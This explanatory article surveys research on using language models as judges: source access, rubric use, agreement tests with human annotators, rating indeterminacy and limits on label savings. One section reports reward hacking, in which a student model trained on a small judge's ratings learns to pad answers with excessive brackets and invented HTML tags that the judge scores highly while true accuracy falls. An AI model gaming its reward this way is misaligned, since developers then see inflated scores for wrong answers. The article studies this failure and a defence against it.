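Some errors can't be detected by any judge that sees only the answer. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) gives the example of a user who asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house. A system retrieved three passages and replied that they didn't contain enough information. A judge that saw only this reply found nothing wrong in three runs. When it also saw the passages, it pointed out that the first one gave a price range.

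Kumar and colleagues measured how access to the source affects judges' accuracy on LLM-AggreFact, a collection of texts labeled by whether a source supports them. They used balanced accuracy, which averages the share of faulty items a judge flags and the share of sound items it leaves alone, so guessing scores 0.5. Three judges scored 0.565 to 0.587 without the source and 0.775 to 0.795 with it. The most expensive judge cost at least ten times as much as the cheapest, yet it did worse without the source than the cheapest did with it.

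A reference answer helped judges on questions with a single answer, but it can be a poor substitute for the source. On news summaries, judges that saw a correct reference summary instead of the article had a balanced accuracy of 0.552, no better than judges that saw neither. Judges that saw both lost 82% of the gain in precision that came from seeing the article alone. Two good summaries can include different facts, so a difference from the reference is not necessarily an error.

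### RAND's comparison of graders

A judge can also receive an expert's rubric. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), a RAND study, compared five ways of using one, with expert grades as the stand-in for true quality. The simplest gave the model the original rubric and asked for a grade in a single call. The other four had a model rewrite the rubric, split it into weighted criteria, check a list of items one at a time, or use software to optimise the prompt on synthetic examples.

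The table gives GPT-4.1's average distance from the expert grade, as a fraction of the scale. The fourth column uses weighted criteria in the first two rows and separate items in the last two.

| Work graded | Original rubric | Rewritten rubric | Criteria or items | Optimised prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School essays | 0.134 | 0.131 | 0.136 | 0.202 |
| Replies to harmful requests | 0.098 | 0.436 | 0.235 | 0.469 |
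| Biology answers | 0.120 | 0.129 | 0.144 | 0.122 |
| DNA-ordering tasks by AI agents | 0.038 | 0.133 | 0.086 | 0.188 |

The original rubric was best or nearly best on all four. RAND's headline figure of 9 to 25 percentage points is the reduction in error compared with weaker graders. Those graders were the small model GPT-4.1 nano on the DNA tasks and Prometheus, an older model trained for grading, on harmful requests. GPT-4.1's actual errors with the original rubric were 4% to 13% of the scale.

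Dev and colleagues also had three non-experts grade the essays and three grade the biology answers. Their average errors were 0.159 and 0.187, larger than GPT-4.1's, and the graders cost more than a thousand times as much as the model. After the researchers allowed for differences between individual graders, the model's advantage in accuracy was still statistically significant on essays but not on biology.

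Breaking the task into parts helped some weaker models. Claude 3.5 Haiku's error on the biology answers fell from 0.263 to 0.155 when it checked one item at a time. Adding up yes-or-no criteria may therefore be useful for a small judge and unnecessary for a stronger one.

A grader can have a small average error without being able to tell good work from bad. With optimised prompts, four different models had the same error on the DNA tasks, 0.188, probably because they gave every attempt the same score.

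### When a judge can replace a person

Researchers often report how well a judge agrees with people without saying how much agreement is enough. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a test with a yes-or-no result. At least three people and the judge rate the same 50 to 100 items. The tester then leaves out one person at a time and checks whether the judge's ratings or that person's are closer to those of the remaining people.

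Suppose three people rate an answer 6, 7 and 9, and the judge rates it 7. When the third person is left out, the judge's rating is on average 0.5 points from the other two people's ratings, and the third person's is 2.5 points from them, so the judge wins on this item. A tie counts as a win for both.

The tester then computes the share of items on which the judge did at least as well as the person, and the share on which the person did at least as well as the judge. Because the judge is cheaper, its share may be slightly lower than the person's. The tester sets an allowance, such as 0.1, and uses a statistical test to check that the judge's share is above the person's share minus the allowance. The tester repeats this for each person and corrects for running several tests. The judge passes overall if it succeeds against at least half of the people.

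Calderon and colleagues tried six models and four prompting techniques on ten datasets, each with 3 to 13 annotators. On nine datasets, at least one combination of model and technique passed. This doesn't show that a typical judge passed, since up to 24 combinations were tried on each dataset. A developer who tries many prompts and keeps the best should retest it on new items. Adding examples to the prompt generally helped, while asking for reasoning or combining several judges did not.

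The procedure works poorly on items on which competent people disagree. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, three examiners gave the same law answer 1, 7 and 8. The first examiner gave minimal credit because the answer left out a section of the law that the examiner considered decisive. Three model judges also noticed the omission but considered the reasoning acceptable, and they gave the answer 5.5, 5.5 and 6. More careful reading wouldn't settle how many points to deduct for the omission.

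Such an item has more than one defensible rating, a problem known as rating indeterminacy, and averaging hides this. The examiners' average is 5.3, so a judge that gives 5.5 looks almost perfect although no examiner gave a similar mark. The judge also does well in the alternative annotator test because, whichever examiner is left out, it is at least as close to the other two as that examiner is. But with a threshold of 7, two of the three examiners would keep the answer and the judge would reject it.

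Leaving out disputed items makes judges look more accurate than they would be in use. Krumdick and colleagues excluded the 14% of answers on which their annotators reached no clear verdict, and the annotators were unanimous on only 54%. On one set of safety ratings studied by Bavaresco and colleagues, a single person's agreement with the combined human verdict was only 0.27, and GPT-4o's was −0.24. A developer can keep every person's rating instead of an average, and ask people to mark all the ratings they would accept. A judge's 5.5 would then count as an error if nobody accepted it, while either a 1 or a 7 might be acceptable.

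### How many human labels a judge can save

A developer could estimate how often a student is right by labeling a few answers by hand and having a judge assess the rest. Suppose the judge passes 76% of 10,000 answers. On 100 hand-labeled answers, the true pass rate is 4 percentage points higher than the judge's. Adding the difference gives a corrected estimate of 80%.

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, calculate how much such corrections can save when both labels and verdicts are yes or no. Even with unlimited verdicts and the best possible weighting, n human labels are worth at most

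n / (1 − ρ²)

labels, where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human labels. Their main theorem covers judges that agree with the labels at least half the time, but no more often than the assessed model is right. For these judges ρ² is at most 0.5, so the judge can at best double the value of the labels.

The saving is often much smaller. Suppose a student is right 80% of the time, and the judge passes 85% of its right answers and rejects 60% of its wrong ones. The judge agrees with the labels 80% of the time, but ρ² is only 0.18, so 100 labels with the judge are worth about 122 without it. If a student is right 90% of the time and the judge passes 90% of answers at random, the judge agrees with the labels 82% of the time but saves no labels.

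Without a correction, a judge can also rank models better than itself in the wrong order. Suppose a judge answers 80 of 100 true-or-false questions correctly. One model gets the same 80 right plus 5 more, and a second gets the same 80 right plus 10 more. Scored against the judge's answers, the first model gets 95 and the second, better model gets 90, because each extra correct answer counts as a mistake.

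In tests on MMLU and MT-Bench, judges' yes-or-no verdicts doubled the value of the labels only when leading models assessed the much weaker Llama-2-7B. Using a judge's probabilities instead of its verdicts helped consistently, as expected scores often do. With probabilities, Llama-3.1-405B slightly more than doubled the value of the labels when it judged the somewhat weaker Llama-3-70B.

The theorem doesn't apply when judging is much easier than answering, or when the judge makes fewer mistakes than the assessed model. A judge that makes half as many mistakes as the model could multiply the value of the labels by up to four. A teacher much stronger than its student may therefore save more labels early in training than after the student catches up. The theorem limits how well a judge can measure a model's average performance, but it doesn't directly limit how much a student learns from the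 judge's ratings.

### When a student trains on the rating

Agreement measured before training describes the answers the student writes at that point. Suppose a judge rates 999 of 1,000 answers correctly but gives top marks to one wrong answer because of its odd formatting. Each time the student uses that formatting, it gets a high reward and becomes more likely to use it again. If the student eventually formats every answer that way, the judge's accuracy on the student's wrong answers falls to zero, although the judge hasn't changed.

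Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) observed this kind of failure in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They trained Qwen2.5 students with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. The judge, Qwen2.5-1.5B, received the problem, the correct answer and the student's work, and rated correctness from 1 to 5. This rating was the reward, and a separate program measured the answers' true accuracy.

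When the smaller student trained without any safeguard, the judge's ratings rose sharply while true accuracy peaked early and then fell. The student had learned to add excessive brackets and invented HTML tags, which the judge rated highly. Training didn't divide by the group's standard deviation, so the failure can't have been caused by that step magnifying small gaps between ratings. Giving the judge the correct answer didn't prevent the failure.

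One common safeguard is a KL penalty, which lowers the reward as the student's probabilities move away from those it started with. Ackermann and colleagues propose gradient regularisation instead. The gradient describes how much the average reward would change if each of the student's parameters changed slightly. Training then maximises

average reward − γ · (length of the gradient)²,

where γ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty steers the student away from places where a small change produces a large jump in the rating. The researchers argue that true quality usually changes more gradually, so a sudden jump is more likely to come from a flaw in the judge.

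The table gives percentage accuracy on the test problems. The columns for exact checks show the same students' accuracy when a program checked the final answer and format during training.

| Training | 0.5B student, judge | 0.5B student, exact checks | 1.5B student, judge | 1.5B student, exact checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.0 | 3.0 | 37.5 | 37.5 |
| No safeguard | 20.7 | 52.1 | 1.9 | 72.9 |
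| KL penalty | 24.2 | 44.2 | 55.5 | 72.4 |
| Gradient regularisation | 41.0 | 56.2 | 67.8 | 75.7 |

The larger student lost almost all its ability when it trained on the judge's ratings without a safeguard. Gradient regularisation prevented this and beat the KL penalty for both students. Exact checks still did better than gradient regularisation, by 15.2 points for the smaller student and 7.9 for the larger. The results for the 1.5-billion-parameter student come from single runs. The judge was also small, and a stronger one should be harder to exploit. The researchers note that their method could fail if a flaw in the judge gave high ratings to a wide range of similar wrong answers, because there would be no sudden jump in the rating to penalise.

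A poor judge's feedback can make answers worse even when no model is trained on it. Kumar and colleagues had a model revise its answers after feedback from a judge that hadn't seen the instructions. The share of requirements that the answers met fell from 84% to 70%. Simply telling the model to revise raised the share to 87%, and a correct list of the unmet requirements raised it to 90%.

### Checks on a small sample

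Before relying on a judge, a developer can have three people rate 50 to 100 of the student's own answers and run the alternative annotator test. The sample should include several answers to each question, because a judge can agree with people overall but still rank the answers to the same question poorly, as Landesberg found. A sample this small gives only a rough estimate. If the judge agrees with people on 88 of 100 answers, the margin of error is about 6 percentage points either way. Keeping the three ratings separate shows which answers have no single right rating.

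Testing a judge on control answers is an easier first check. *GPBam* (2026), a benchmark of German law exams, gives its judges three control answers for each case: the reference solution, the solution to a different case and an answer that only repeats the facts. A judge that doesn't rate the first far above the other two is unusable. The developer should also compare the judge's average error with that of a constant score, since RAND's results suggest that a grader can give everything the same mark and still have a modest error.

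The judge should then answer the questions itself, without seeing the student's work. If it agrees with people much less on the questions it gets wrong, as in Krumdick and colleagues' study, it needs human-checked reference answers for questions of that kind. For summaries and other work based on documents, Kumar and colleagues' results favour giving the judge the source documents instead of reference answers.

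For a threshold or a yes-or-no reward, the developer should count wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected answers separately. The legal judge reached 88.3% agreement, yet it rejected 15% of good answers. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) includes both error rates in its estimate of a model's performance and allows them to differ between groups of answers.

If the student trains on the ratings, the developer has to repeat the comparison during training, using new answers and a measure that doesn't depend on the judge. The developer should inspect the highest-rated answers most closely, because those are where Ackermann and colleagues' students put their brackets and tags. If the ratings rise while the independent measure falls, the developer should stop training and return to an earlier version of the student. Between these checks, the developer can use the length of the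 gradient as a warning sign. It requires no human labels, and it rose as the judge's ratings and true accuracy began to diverge.
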